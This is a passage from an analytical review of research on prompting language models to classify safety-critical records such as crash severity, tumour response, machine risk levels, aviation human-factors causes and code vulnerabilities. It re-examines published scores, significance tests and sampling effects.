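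Zhen and colleagues softened the label because they suspected safety training had made the models reluctant to call a crash fatal. They mention that engineers could add knowledge to the narratives, for example that children and old people without seat belts are more vulnerable, but they didn't test this.

The macro-F1 scores were:

| Model | Neither | Reasoning | Rewording | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
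| Llama-3-70B | 45.41 | 47.47 | 47.55 | 35.81 | −13.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.12 | 20.73 | 37.98 | 35.09 | −5.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.18 | 24.96 | 31.20 | 40.33 | +2.35 |

For Llama-3-70B, reasoning raised the score by about 2 points under the original label but lowered it by nearly 12 points under the softer one. The interaction is therefore 35.81 − 47.55 − 47.47 + 45.41 = −13.80 points.

### What the softer label changed

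Rewording had its largest effect on GPT-3.5. Under the original label, the model identified none of the 50 fatal crashes. Its scores imply that it labelled about 148 of the 150 crashes "serious injury". Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 33% for guessing. With the softer label and no reasoning, it identified 31 of the fatal crashes (62% recall). A 31-to-0 split would occur by chance about once in a billion tries, so the effect is real despite the small sample.

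The model also applied the softer label to non-fatal crashes. The rate, estimated from the published scores, was about 28% for serious-injury crashes and 13% for minor-injury ones. Since the rate rose with severity, GPT-3.5 could evidently distinguish severe crashes from mild ones to some extent, an ability the original label had hidden.

One possible reason is that safety training discourages use of the word "fatal". But Llama-3-70B, which also went through safety training, recognised 44% of the fatal crashes under the original label, and its published reasoning traces support "Fatal accident" without hedging. Another possible reason is that the new label makes the task easier. "Fatal accident" means that someone died, while "potentially fatal outcomes" also covers many crashes that everyone survived. Testing a neutral code such as "class 3", defined as a crash in which at least one person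 died, would help to separate the two explanations.

The same confound can affect any test of expert knowledge in prompts. If a team adds decision rules and renames the classes in the same prompt, any improvement may come entirely from the new names.

### Why both changes together hurt the largest model

The recall for each class shows where Llama-3-70B's negative interaction comes from:

| Class | Neither | Reasoning | Rewording | Both |
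|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 44% | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| Serious injury | 34% | 64% | 66% | 64% |
| Minor or none | 58% | 38% | 22% | 2% |

Prompting the model to reason and rewording the labels each nearly doubled its recall of serious-injury crashes, but combining them brought no further gain. Recall of minor crashes fell by 20 percentage points with reasoning, 36 with rewording and 56, the sum of the two, with both. The combination left the model recognising one minor crash out of 50. Both changes seem to have pushed the model towards more severe labels.

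The combined prompt may also not have made every model reason before choosing a label. In the published examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B gave the label first and then justified it, although the prompt asked for the label at the end, so the written justification can't have influenced the label. Llama-3-8B gave its reasons first, and it was the only model that scored higher with the combined prompt than with rewording alone. One example per model is weak evidence, but it would be easy to check the order in all the replies.

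### How little 150 crashes can establish

Under the original label, reasoning raised the number of crashes Llama-3-70B classified correctly from 68 to 71 out of 150. At an accuracy near 46%, the margin of error for a sample of this size is about 8 percentage points, or 12 crashes, either way.

The difference would not be significant in a paired test either. Zhen and colleagues don't publish the paired counts, but the recalls set minimums for them. Reasoning must have correctly classified at least 15 serious-injury crashes that the reworded labels got wrong, and misclassified at least 10 minor and 2 fatal crashes that they got right. McNemar's statistic is therefore at most (15 − 12)² / (15 + 12) = 0.33, far below the 3.84 needed for significance.

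The interactions are even less certain. In crashes classified correctly, they are −13, −7 and +6 for the three models, in the order of the first table. If the four scores had independent errors, the margin of error would be about 24 crashes either way. Using the same crashes for every score should narrow it, but the published scores don't show by how much. These data don't support Zhen and colleagues' conclusion that combining the two changes suits small models better than large ones.

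The balanced sample also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in the full dataset. In the sample, about 60% of the crashes that GPT-3.5 gave the softer label were fatal. If it flagged each class at the same rate as in the sample across all 292,110 records, it would flag about 3,000 of the 4,760 fatal records and roughly 50,000 others, for a precision of between 5 and 6%.

Zhen and colleagues write that reasoning gave Llama-3-70B a substantial gain on both serious-injury and minor crashes, but their table shows that its recall of minor crashes fell from 58% to 38%. The mistake remains in the journal version of *Leveraging Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought and Prompt Engineering* (2024).

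The later paper *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) also overstates the benefit, crediting chain-of-thought in this experiment with accuracy gains of up to 9 points. Under the original label, the gains from reasoning were 1.3 to 2.0 points. The closest figure is Llama-3-8B's 9.1-point gain in macro-F1 when reasoning was added to the softer label, but its accuracy rose by only 5.3 points in that comparison.

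### Outcomes that the record leaves open

Zhen and colleagues also tried prompts with three worked examples, one from each class. In the fatal example, a 60-year-old woman wearing a seat belt hit a wombat at night on a road with a 100 km/h limit. No other vehicle was involved. A code in the record refers to a tree, so the car may have left the road, but the narrative doesn't include this. In the serious-injury example, two vehicles collided head-on on a road with the same limit. Most engineers would probably guess from these narratives that the head-on collision was the deadlier one.

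These labels depend on facts that the records leave out. The records give the speed limit but not the speed at impact, and they omit the driver's health and how soon an ambulance arrived. Researchers who want a clinical measure of harm may need another source. *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* (2025) takes its injury scores from a trauma registry linked to the crash data.

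Statisticians call such missing influences unobserved heterogeneity, and they put a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose 100 crashes have identical records, and 60 ended with minor injuries, 38 with serious ones and 2 with a death. A classifier that gives the same label to identical records can get at most 60 right, and to do so it must miss both deaths. In general, for records *x* and classes *y*,

> highest possible accuracy = average over *x* of the largest P(y | x).

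Reasoning may help a model estimate these probabilities, but it can't raise the limit on accuracy. It can also present a guess as a finding. In one published trace, Llama-3-70B infers from the 100 km/h speed limit that the vehicles were travelling fast, then counts high speed as evidence of severity. The same trace includes the statement that "the outcome of the crash is not specified".

For a record like this, a probability is more useful than a label. A 2% chance of death might justify sending an air ambulance even though "minor injury" is the most likely outcome. This matters less for other labels, such as the type of collision, which is usually clear from the narrative.

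### CrashSage: reasoning that flags almost every crash

If missing facts are the main obstacle, training a model on labelled crashes should help only modestly. Zhen and Yang (2025) tested this in *CrashSage* with Washington State records from 2020 to 2022. They used two classes, "no apparent or minor injury" and "serious injury or fatal", and reduced the larger class until severe crashes made up 40% of the data instead of the natural 3.5%. They also separated the description of each crash from its consequences, such as injuries and vehicle damage, so the input wouldn't reveal the label.

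The reasoning prompt asked the model to analyse the crash "with careful reasoning first". All four models scored lower with it than with the direct prompt. In the table below, severe crashes are the positive class, and each cell gives the direct result followed by the reasoning result:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 → 36.9 | 59% → 96% | 18% → 92% |
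| GPT-4o-mini | 67.1 → 37.2 | 45% → 94% | 11% → 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.3 → 50.7 | 57% → 93% | 23% → 75% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.5 → 60.6 | 84% → 86% | 51% → 57% |

The recalls and false positive rates are estimates because Zhen and Yang publish only averages over the two classes. A test set of 664 crashes, 274 of them severe, reproduces all their published scores for these prompts.

By these estimates, GPT-4o flagged nearly every crash as severe after reasoning. It caught about 100 more severe crashes than with the direct prompt and raised about 285 more false alarms. An operator could have done just as well by keeping the direct prompt's flags and flagging nine in ten of the remaining crashes at random. The same is true of GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3-8B also flagged far more crashes after reasoning, but it did better than random flagging would have.

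On the test set, GPT-4o's extra flags would be worthwhile if a miss were more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. On Washington's actual mix of crashes, the same rates would produce about 56 extra false alarms for each extra severe crash caught, so a miss would have to be more than about 56 times as bad.

Zhen and Yang suggest that the extra reasoning steps led the models to over-interpret the narratives. This is plausible because crash reports contain plenty of hazards to list but rarely a note that no one was seriously hurt. Misread replies, as in the MedGemma test, could also have contributed, since a reasoning trace can include "serious injury or fatal" merely as a possibility. Reading a few dozen of GPT-4o's replies would show whether they were misread.

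Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) produced the best model, a Llama-3-8B with a macro-F1 of 73.6, an accuracy of 74.0%, an estimated recall of 76% and an estimated false positive rate of 27%. But GPT-4o reached 72.3% accuracy with the direct prompt and no training on crash data, a difference of about 11 crashes in 664. Two worked examples brought Llama-3-70B to 71.8%. Because such different methods all reached between about 72 and 74%, the information in the crash records may be what limits accuracy, although a larger model with more training data might still do better.

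An even smaller model gained little from reasoning. *MARBLE* (Qasim and Zhang, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on British crashes with four severity classes, where guessing would score about 25% on a balanced sample. The model scored 25.8% with a basic prompt, 27.6% with reasoning and 29.1% with self-consistency. Conventional classifiers trained on 500 crashes per class scored 40–46%.

Qasim and Zhang's own system scored 89.5%. It combines a conventional classifier with several small language models, each of which receives only some of the crash details, such as the weather or the location. This result is hard to reconcile with the others, because dividing a record among models adds no information. An accidental leak of the outcome into the input would produce a score like this, so it needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

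### Fatal crashes in a natural sample

In *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee*, Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026) show how much the mix of crashes affects the scores. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to choose among five severity classes and did not test a reasoning prompt. Tennessee recorded 624,392 crashes over three years, of which 0.53% were fatal.

| Test set | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for fatal crashes |
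|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3,000 | 10 | 81.4% | 46.8 | 17.4 |
| Equal numbers per class | 2,465 | 493 | 58.0% | 57.7 | 65.9 |

The model's score of 81.4% on the random sample is only 2.6 points higher than the 78.8% it would get by always answering "no apparent injury". The F1 of 17.4 for fatal crashes is very uncertain because it is based on only ten crashes. Each row also comes from a separately trained model, so the gap between 17.4 and 65.9 reflects the training data as well as the test set. Even so, false alarms are bound to lower precision when almost all crashes are non-fatal.

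In a separate run, Saroj and colleagues trained a model on the whole random sample of 20,000 crashes and tested it on the same crashes. Its F1 for fatal crashes was 98.5. The model had apparently memorised the 99 deaths in the sample, which did little to help it recognise new ones.

Saroj and colleagues also warn that crash records can contain facts that investigators collected after the crash, some of which may reveal the injuries. A classifier that uses such facts may be useful for checking old records, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would judge a crash's severity before the ambulance arrives.

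## Classification by written rules: tumour response, machine risk levels and collision types

Crash severity is hard to classify partly because the records omit much of what decides it. For some other safety-critical labels, experts have written down how the label follows from the facts, so a prompt can contain the whole procedure. A model must then recall the rule, follow its steps in order and sometimes do simple arithmetic. A good experiment would test these separately, because failures to recall a threshold and errors in calculation need different fixes.

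### Tumour response: two percentages with different starting points

During cancer treatment, radiologists measure selected tumours on each scan and add up their diameters. The Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumors (RECIST) turn these totals into a label. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

- Complete response: all the tumours have disappeared.
- Partial response: the total is at least 30% below the baseline, which is the total before treatment.
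- Progressive disease: the total is at least 20% and at least 5 mm above the smallest total so far, or a new tumour has appeared.
- Stable disease: none of the above applies.

Suppose a patient's total was 100 mm at baseline, fell to 60 mm and is now 74 mm.

> change from baseline = (74 − 100) / 100 = −26%
>
> change from smallest total = (74 − 60) / 60 = +23%

The disease has progressed, although the total is still well below the baseline. Someone who compared it only with the baseline would choose "stable disease", and the patient might stay on a drug that has stopped working. The order of the checks also matters, because a total can meet the conditions for both partial response and progression, and progression takes precedence. This would happen if the smallest total had been 50 mm and the current one were 62 mm, which is 38% below the baseline and 24% above the smallest value.

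In *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models*, Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 142 radiology reports from one hospital in Munich. The reports listed the baseline and smallest totals, and the researchers removed the radiologists' final labels. The model could also answer "baseline" for a first scan.

None of the prompts contained a RECIST rule. The direct prompt assigned the role of a board-certified radiologist and listed five abbreviations to choose from. The other main prompt assigned a similar role and asked for step-by-step reasoning in generic terms. With both prompts, the model had to recall the thresholds from its training.

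Accuracy was 72% with the direct prompt and 81% with reasoning and self-consistency. The published recalls give the number of correct labels in each class:

| True label | Reports | Direct | Reasoning + voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32 | 27 | 17 |
| Complete response | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Partial response | 58 | 46 | 50 |
| Stable disease | 35 | 14 | 33 |
| Progressive disease | 11 | 10 | 10 |
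| All | 142 | 102 | 115 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in stable disease. The model wrongly labelled 19 reports "partial response" with the direct prompt and 2 with the reasoning prompt. The most likely explanation is that the model treated any shrinkage as a partial response when it answered directly, but checked it against the 30% threshold when it reasoned. This fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning helps most with calculation.

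Recall didn't change for progression, the most urgent label, but false alarms fell from 7 to 3. A false alarm could end a treatment that is working.

When asked to reason, the model also classified 10 fewer baseline reports correctly, although its accuracy on follow-up scans rose from 68% to 89%. The request to reason about tumour response may have led it to look for a change even when there was no earlier scan to compare. Adding a one-sentence instruction to answer "baseline" in that case might prevent most of these errors.

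The published significance test can't be right if it compares these same labels. Mergen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0000 for the difference between the two prompts. But the table implies that at least 23 reports were right only with reasoning and at least 10 only with the direct prompt. McNemar's statistic is therefore at most

> χ² = (23 − 10)² / (23 + 10) = 169 / 33 ≈ 5.1

which gives a p-value of at least 0.024. Multiplying by three, as their correction for three comparisons requires, raises it to 0.07. The improvement on follow-up scans looks more solid than this, though it is a subset that I picked after seeing the results.

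The design also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of voting. With the direct prompt, the model gave one answer with randomness off, while with the reasoning prompt it produced five traces with randomness on, and the researchers took the majority label. Scoring a single trace and taking a vote over five direct answers would show how much each contributed. The researchers didn't keep the traces, so no one can check whether the model used the smallest total correctly.

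Worked examples did not help. With five per class, accuracy was 65% on the 117 reports left for testing, and the model labelled 19 of these "complete response" when only one was. The examples were excerpts of at most 450 characters, so many may have omitted the measurements that determined the label.

There is little other research to compare this with. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors* found only four eligible studies, two of which used the text of radiology reports.

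### Machine safety: a graph with eight branches

Factories use safety functions to protect people from machines, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses it. The international standard ISO 13849-1 sets out how reliable each function must be, on a scale from level a (lowest) to level e (highest). An engineer answers three questions about the hazard and reads the required level from a graph:

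| Severity of injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

Suppose an operator loads a press by hand every minute, and the press could crush the operator's hand. The injury would be serious, and the exposure is frequent. The light curtain needs level d if the press closes slowly enough for the operator to pull away, and level e if it doesn't.

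The graph amounts to a small sum. With each input coded as 0 for the milder answer and 1 for the worse one,

> level = 2 × severity + exposure + avoidance

where 0 means level a and 4 means level e. A mistake about exposure or avoidance moves the result by one level, and a mistake about severity moves it by two.

In 2025, six models (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner) classified hazards under different prompts. One prompt included the text of the graph, one included instructions to assess severity, exposure and avoidance in turn, one included both, and one included neither. Two more prompts added similar hazards from a database, with their correct levels. Most of these models have built-in reasoning, so omitting the instructions removed only the reasoning that the prompt requested.

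The first 100 hazard descriptions used the standard's own wording and stated all three inputs explicitly. All six models scored at least 99% when the prompt included the graph. With only the steps, scores ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini. With neither, o3-mini scored 45%. Using both the graph and the steps gave slightly lower accuracy and slower replies than using the graph alone.

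The rule was decisive here because a model can assess all three inputs correctly and still be unable to determine which level they lead to. With the tumour reports, by contrast, Llama had evidently already learned much of RECIST in training. The criteria are well known in medicine, and training data probably contains far more about them than about the risk graph.

A safety engineer wrote the other 100 descriptions in ordinary workplace language, using phrases such as "limited clearance" instead of the standard's terms. Several models scored only 55–60% on these when the prompt included neither the graph nor the steps. For most models, the graph alone was again the best prompt or statistically tied with it.

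The steps had mixed effects when the prompt also contained the graph and the similar hazards. The published cases allow a paired comparison over the 100 descriptions:

| Model | Right only without steps | Right only with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 3 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 |

Only Claude's result is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.04, exact test), and one such result among six models is weak evidence.

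The most common mistake was to judge a hazard harder to avoid than it was. For a splash of molten metal, three models chose level e instead of d, and the reason in the published traces was that workers don't always wear protective equipment. Under the standard, avoidance depends on features of the hazard itself, such as how fast it develops and how much warning it gives. Many of the similar hazards in the prompt were described as "scarcely possible" to avoid, which made this mistake more likely.

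Scores also varied by about 3–5% between runs, even with randomness at the lowest setting each provider allowed. An engineer who classified the same hazard twice could get two different required levels, which would be hard to justify to an auditor.

### Leaving the final rule to code

A model could extract the graph's three inputs, and one line of ordinary code could then apply the graph to compute the level. The same inputs would then always give the same level, and a revision of the standard would require changing the code instead of a new round of prompt testing.

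However, code would fix few of the wrong labels. The models applied the graph almost perfectly when the description stated the inputs, so most of their errors on the engineer's descriptions probably came from misreading the inputs. If a model reads each input correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right for only 86% of hazards. Clearer definitions of the inputs would help more. For the molten metal, a sentence saying that inconsistent use of protective equipment doesn't make a hazard unavoidable might have been enough.

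The stronger argument for code is that it exposes errors a correct label can hide. In one case, o3-mini judged a noise hazard to be serious, seldom encountered and avoidable. Those inputs lead to level c, but the model answered d, which happened to match the reference answer and so counted as a success for step-by-step reasoning. Code would have returned c, and a reviewer comparing that with the reference answer would have found that at least one input was wrong.

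Two wrong inputs can also cancel out and leave the level correct. For example, a slight injury gives level b if exposure is rare and avoidance is scarcely possible, and also if exposure is frequent and avoidance is possible. Tests of such a system should therefore score the three inputs as well as the level.

RECIST can be divided in the same way. *WiNGPT-32B* describes a language model that does the assessment in steps: extracting the tumours, adding up their diameters, comparing totals over time, looking for new tumours and assigning the label. Ordinary code could do the sums and comparisons. But if the model overlooks a new tumour in the report, the code will return "partial response" with no sign of the error. RECIST also includes judgements that are hard to program, such as whether unmeasured tumours have clearly grown.

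I would still let code apply the final rule when the inputs are few and well defined. The inputs the model extracts are much easier to check than a page of reasoning, and a person can correct one without redoing the rest.

### Collision types: rules that rely on common sense

Some written rules work only if the reader interprets them sensibly. Wang, Kovaceva and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives*, gave models summaries of US crashes and asked how the vehicles had collided, with seven labels that include rear-end, head-on, angle and two kinds of sideswipe. The prompt gave definitions checked by experts, then clarification rules based on expert advice and a pilot study.

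The clarification rules include these:

- If the collision happened at or near an intersection, choose "angle".
- If it happened elsewhere and the vehicles were travelling in the same direction, choose "sideswipe, same direction".
- If it happened elsewhere and they were travelling in opposite directions, choose "sideswipe, opposite direction".

Taken literally, these rules never produce "rear-end" or "head-on". They would classify a motorway crash in which one car hits the back of another as a sideswipe, which contradicts the definitions in the same prompt. The rules presumably apply only when the definitions leave some doubt, but the prompt doesn't include that condition.

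The larger models evidently didn't follow them to the letter. The table shows results on 2,000 crashes, with and without training on about 3,000 labelled ones:

| Model | Trained on crash data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 90.9% | 67.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | No | 91.4% | 69.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 34.3% | 21.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 96.1% | 84.8 |
| BERT | Yes | 92.9% | 63.7 |

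BERT, a small, older language model, was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o even though it received no definitions or rules. It learned the annotators' conventions from the labelled crashes. Its lower macro-F1 suggests that it did worse on the rare classes, where it had few examples to learn from. Llama-3-8B did best after training, when it had both the written rules and the labelled crashes.

Wang and colleagues call their prompt chain-of-thought, but it ends with an instruction to reply with a single number and no explanation. They acknowledge that the models wrote no intermediate steps. The prompt therefore supplies domain knowledge but does not elicit reasoning, so its results do not show whether reasoning helps.

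They also didn't test the prompt without its definitions or clarification rules. Llama-3-8B may have scored 34% before training because it applied the rules literally, or for some other reason. Rerunning the 2,000 crashes without the clarification rules would be an easy way to find out.

In the crash database, a program already applies this final rule. Investigators record facts such as what each vehicle struck, and the program derives the manner of collision from them. A language model could extract the same facts from the summary and pass them to that program. This would avoid the ambiguous rules, but the model would have to get several facts right instead of one label.

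Wang and colleagues tested the models separately on one of those facts, the crash type of each vehicle, which has 98 possible codes. They took the general configuration of each crash from the database, which left the model at most 14 options. For crashes between two vehicles, GPT-4o was right 64% of the time and the trained Llama-3-8B 77%.

In one published error, a car hit the back of a slower one, and the trained model gave both cars the code for the striking vehicle. Asking the model to write down which car hit which in its reasoning trace before choosing a code might prevent such mistakes, but nobody has tested this on this task.

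Wang and colleagues argue that their trained models sometimes correct the investigators. In one case, investigators chose the code for a car leaving the road because its driver lost control, while the model chose the code for leaving the road under control. The model's code fits the summary better, since the summary mentions no loss of control before the car left the road. But investigators also inspect the scene and the vehicle and interview people, so their code may rest on evidence missing from the summary.

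### Human error in aviation: a fixed order of questions

None of these three tasks clearly shows what the order of steps adds when the knowledge stays the same. *LLM-Driven Life-Cycle Accident Investigation in General Aviation* (Liu, 2025) comes closer, using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Accident investigators use HFACS to sort human errors into unsafe acts, such as a badly executed landing, and the conditions behind them, such as fatigue or poor planning. HFACS provides definitions and an order of questions, but deciding whether a definition fits still takes judgement.

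GPT-4o read witness accounts, mostly from pilots, of 835 accidents involving small aircraft. For each accident, it gave a yes or no answer on ten HFACS labels. The correct answers came from official findings that two experts had recoded. All six prompts referred to HFACS information, so the main difference was how they organised the work. These are the average scores over nine of the labels, leaving out a very rare one:

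| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning request | 36 | 60 | 42 |
| Three worked examples | 37 | 61 | 44 |
| "Let us think step by step" | 43 | 55 | 44 |
| Make a plan, then follow it | 38 | 53 | 40 |
| HFACS questions, all at once | 47 | 68 | 52 |
| HFACS questions, one at a time | 46 | 78 | 54 |

A generic request to reason made the model more cautious, with higher precision and lower recall. The HFACS questions improved both, so they did more than shift the operating point. Asking them one at a time then raised recall by another 10 points with almost no loss of precision. (The thesis gives an average recall of 75 for the last prompt, but its nine scores average 78.)

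The average does not show how much results differed between labels. By the published scores, about 714 of the 835 accidents involved an error of skill or performance. Always answering "yes" to that label would give an F1 of 92, higher than any of the prompts achieved. The questions were more useful for less obvious causes. Only 20 accidents involved a problem with the technological environment, such as the cockpit equipment. The prompt without a reasoning request found 7 of them and raised 46 false alarms, while the one-at-a-time questions found 17 and raised 75. Liu reasonably argues that recall matters more early in an investigation, because investigators can rule out a false lead later but may never return to a cause they missed.

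Liu also merged the questions in stages, using half of the accidents and broader groups of labels. Merging the seven questions about underlying conditions into one lowered the average F1 from 72 to 66. Merging the four questions about unsafe acts as well lowered it to 62. This is the best evidence among these tasks that the steps themselves help. But each question is a separate call to the model, so the full version used more computation. Asking about one cause at a time may also stop the model from reporting only the most striking cause, whatever the order of the questions.

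iHuman Lab's *Human Factor Analysis of Helicopter Accidents using Large Language Models* compared six prompting techniques on 215 fatal accidents and found that tree of thoughts performed best. Its many branches also use far more computation than a single answer, so it is again unclear what caused the gain.

Liu moved part of the logic into code as well. Under HFACS, an error and a deliberate breach of the rules are mutually exclusive, but GPT-4o sometimes reported both when it received all the questions at once, despite an instruction not to. In the version that asked the questions one at a time, the code made that contradiction impossible. The system still identified only 3 of the 17 deliberate breaches, probably because pilots seldom admit to them in their own accounts.

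## Software vulnerabilities: generic reasoning and prompts built on code analysis

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to crash a program, read private data or take control of a machine. Security reviewers follow a fixed procedure to look for these flaws, much as accident investigators work through the HFACS questions. The classification task is to label a piece of code as vulnerable or safe, usually a single function (a named block that does one job). A missed flaw can leave many machines open to attack, but reviewers who get too many false alarms stop reading them.

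### Tracing one value from input to use

Here is a short function in C, which does not automatically check that a program stays inside its lists. The list `sales` holds twelve monthly totals, in positions 0 to 11.

```
int sales_in(int month) {
    if (month < 0) return -1;
    return sales[month];
}
```

The prompts in *Representation Matters* (2026) include a checklist that suits this case:

1. Find the risky operation. The third line reads the list at position `month`.
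2. Trace where the value comes from. The caller supplies `month`, perhaps from a form that a user filled in.
3. Look for a check before the operation. The second line rejects negative numbers.
4. Decide whether the check guards the operation. It sets no upper limit, so 12 gets through and the program reads past the end of the list.
5. Choose the label, which here is "vulnerable".

Changing the second line to `if (month < 0 || month > 11) return -1;` fixes the function. Step 2 is data-flow analysis, which follows a value through the program. Steps 3 and 4 rely on control-flow analysis, which determines the order in which lines can run. A generic reasoning prompt doesn't specify these steps, so the model has to generate them itself.

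Even this label depends on code outside the function. If every caller already rejects months above 11, the original version is harmless. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) criticises earlier tests for often ignoring this context.

### Examples that follow the data

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting of Large Language Models for Discovering and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities*, Nong, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do better after seeing this kind of analysis. They asked GPT-3.5 and two small open models whether a piece of code had a named type of flaw. One test set had 500 pairs of vulnerable and safe synthetic programs, and the other had 500 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from real projects.

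The flow-guided prompt contained worked examples that located the risky statement and followed the data and control flow around it. Other prompts gave examples with labels only, explained the examples line by line, or described the flow analysis without examples. None of the prompts tested used "think step by step", so the line-by-line prompt is the closest to generic reasoning.

These are the results for GPT-3.5. The last two columns are counts worked out from the published recall and precision:

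| Prompt | F1, synthetic code | F1, real code | Vulnerable functions flagged (real) | Repaired functions flagged (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 56.3 | 3.6 | 9 | 8 |
| Examples, labels only | 34.0 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Examples, line by line | 15.2 | 9.0 | 24 | 13 |
| Flow instructions, no examples | 55.8 | 4.6 | 12 | 10 |
| Flow-guided examples | 65.3 | 58.5 | 343 | 331 |

The flow-guided examples gave the best F1 for all three models on both test sets. On real code, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 3.6 to 58.5, but its accuracy rose only from about 50% to 51%. The model went from flagging almost no functions as vulnerable to flagging about two thirds of them, including 331 that developers had already repaired. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have an F1 of 66.7, higher than any model achieved with any prompt in this experiment.

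On synthetic code, the flow-guided prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60.7% to 63.1%, a gain that could be due to chance. The model flagged 347 vulnerable programs, up from 253 with the direct prompt, but it also wrongly flagged 216 safe ones, up from 146. Accuracy rose slightly more than it did on real code, though both gains were small, and F1 rose less.

Missing context is one reason real code was harder. Nong and colleagues examined samples of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed 35% of the missed flaws and 42% of the false alarms on real code to insufficient context, compared with 8% and 7% on synthetic code.

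A further test used 55 flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The model found 22 of them with the flow-guided prompt and 9 with the direct prompt. However, all 55 samples were vulnerable, so a prompt that merely made the model answer "vulnerable" more often would produce the same result.

### Telling a flaw from its repair

A paired test gives the model the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function separately and checks both labels. The two versions of `sales_in` differ by a few characters, and a model that identifies the flaw should label them differently.

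*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced a large dataset of this kind, PrimeVul. Each pair has four possible outcomes: both labels right, both versions flagged, both cleared, or the labels reversed. A pair with the same label twice always contains one right answer, so

> accuracy = 50% + (share both right − share reversed) / 2.

A classifier can do well on ordinary data and still fail to distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version. In PrimeVul's full test set, 97.3% of functions are safe. StarCoder2, a code model that the PrimeVul team trained on the dataset, was 97.0% accurate, slightly worse than always answering "safe". When tested on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, it labelled both correctly in 2.3% of pairs and labelled both safe in 88.3%. Even on a balanced test, a classifier can rely on style or subject matter that is more common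 in vulnerable code, and a repair leaves nearly all of those cues in place.

The PrimeVul team also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the paired functions, with either two examples or a chain-of-thought prompt:

| Model and prompt | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, reasoning | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
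| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.7% | 13.8% | 77.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% |

The team found GPT-4's result slightly encouraging because reasoning more than doubled the share of pairs with both labels right. But in a test of 564 pairs, reasoning added 44 pairs with both labels right and 37 with both wrong. By the formula, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 52.3%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 51.5% to 50.4%. Reasoning made GPT-4 give the two versions different labels more often, without making it much better at labeling them correctly.

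Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Machine*, ran a broader test with 14 models and 386 pairs from real C and C++ projects. They scored the models by balanced accuracy instead of F1. Their domain-informed prompts included examples with reasoning taken from bug reports or a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Another prompt used pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions as examples.

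These additions slightly raised the best score for 11 of the 14 models, perhaps partly by luck, but no combination of model and prompt scored more than 5 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. On average, the models gave both versions the same label in 69.7% of pairs, got both right in 16.3% and got both wrong in 14.0%.

Ordinary tests can still make models look much better. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, describes models as nearly perfect at detecting a single vulnerability in a file, but their recall falls sharply when the file contains several.

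### Fixing one step of the analysis

To find out where the reasoning failed, Steenhoek and colleagues read 300 replies that labelled a function vulnerable. Of the 159 that discussed a bounds check or a null check (a check that a pointer points to something), 80 got it wrong. In the checklist's terms, the models often failed at steps 3 and 4.

The researchers then supplied that information directly. For null-pointer flaws, a static analyser marked where a pointer might be null, where the code used it and where the code checked it. The prompt also set out four steps for combining these facts. Three models made 15 to 70% fewer errors about checks, but their labels barely improved. Steenhoek and colleagues suspect the models failed at later steps, such as working out how variables relate to each other.

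One of their published examples shows how hard it is to grade this kind of reasoning. GPT-4 flagged a multiplication that could overflow a 32-bit number, despite a check on both inputs. The researchers count this as an arithmetic error. Yet the check allows 32,767 × 32,767 × 8, which is about 8.6 billion, while the maximum for an unsigned 32-bit number is about 4.3 billion. Whether the code is safe depends on how large a number another function can accept, and the example doesn't include that function.

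### What has changed with newer models

More recent models seem to misread code less often. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had DeepSeek's deepseek-chat predict the output of short Python programs. As in arithmetic, step-by-step reasoning raised the model's accuracy, from 88–89% to 98–100%. None of the model's 337 statements about the programs' structure was wrong.

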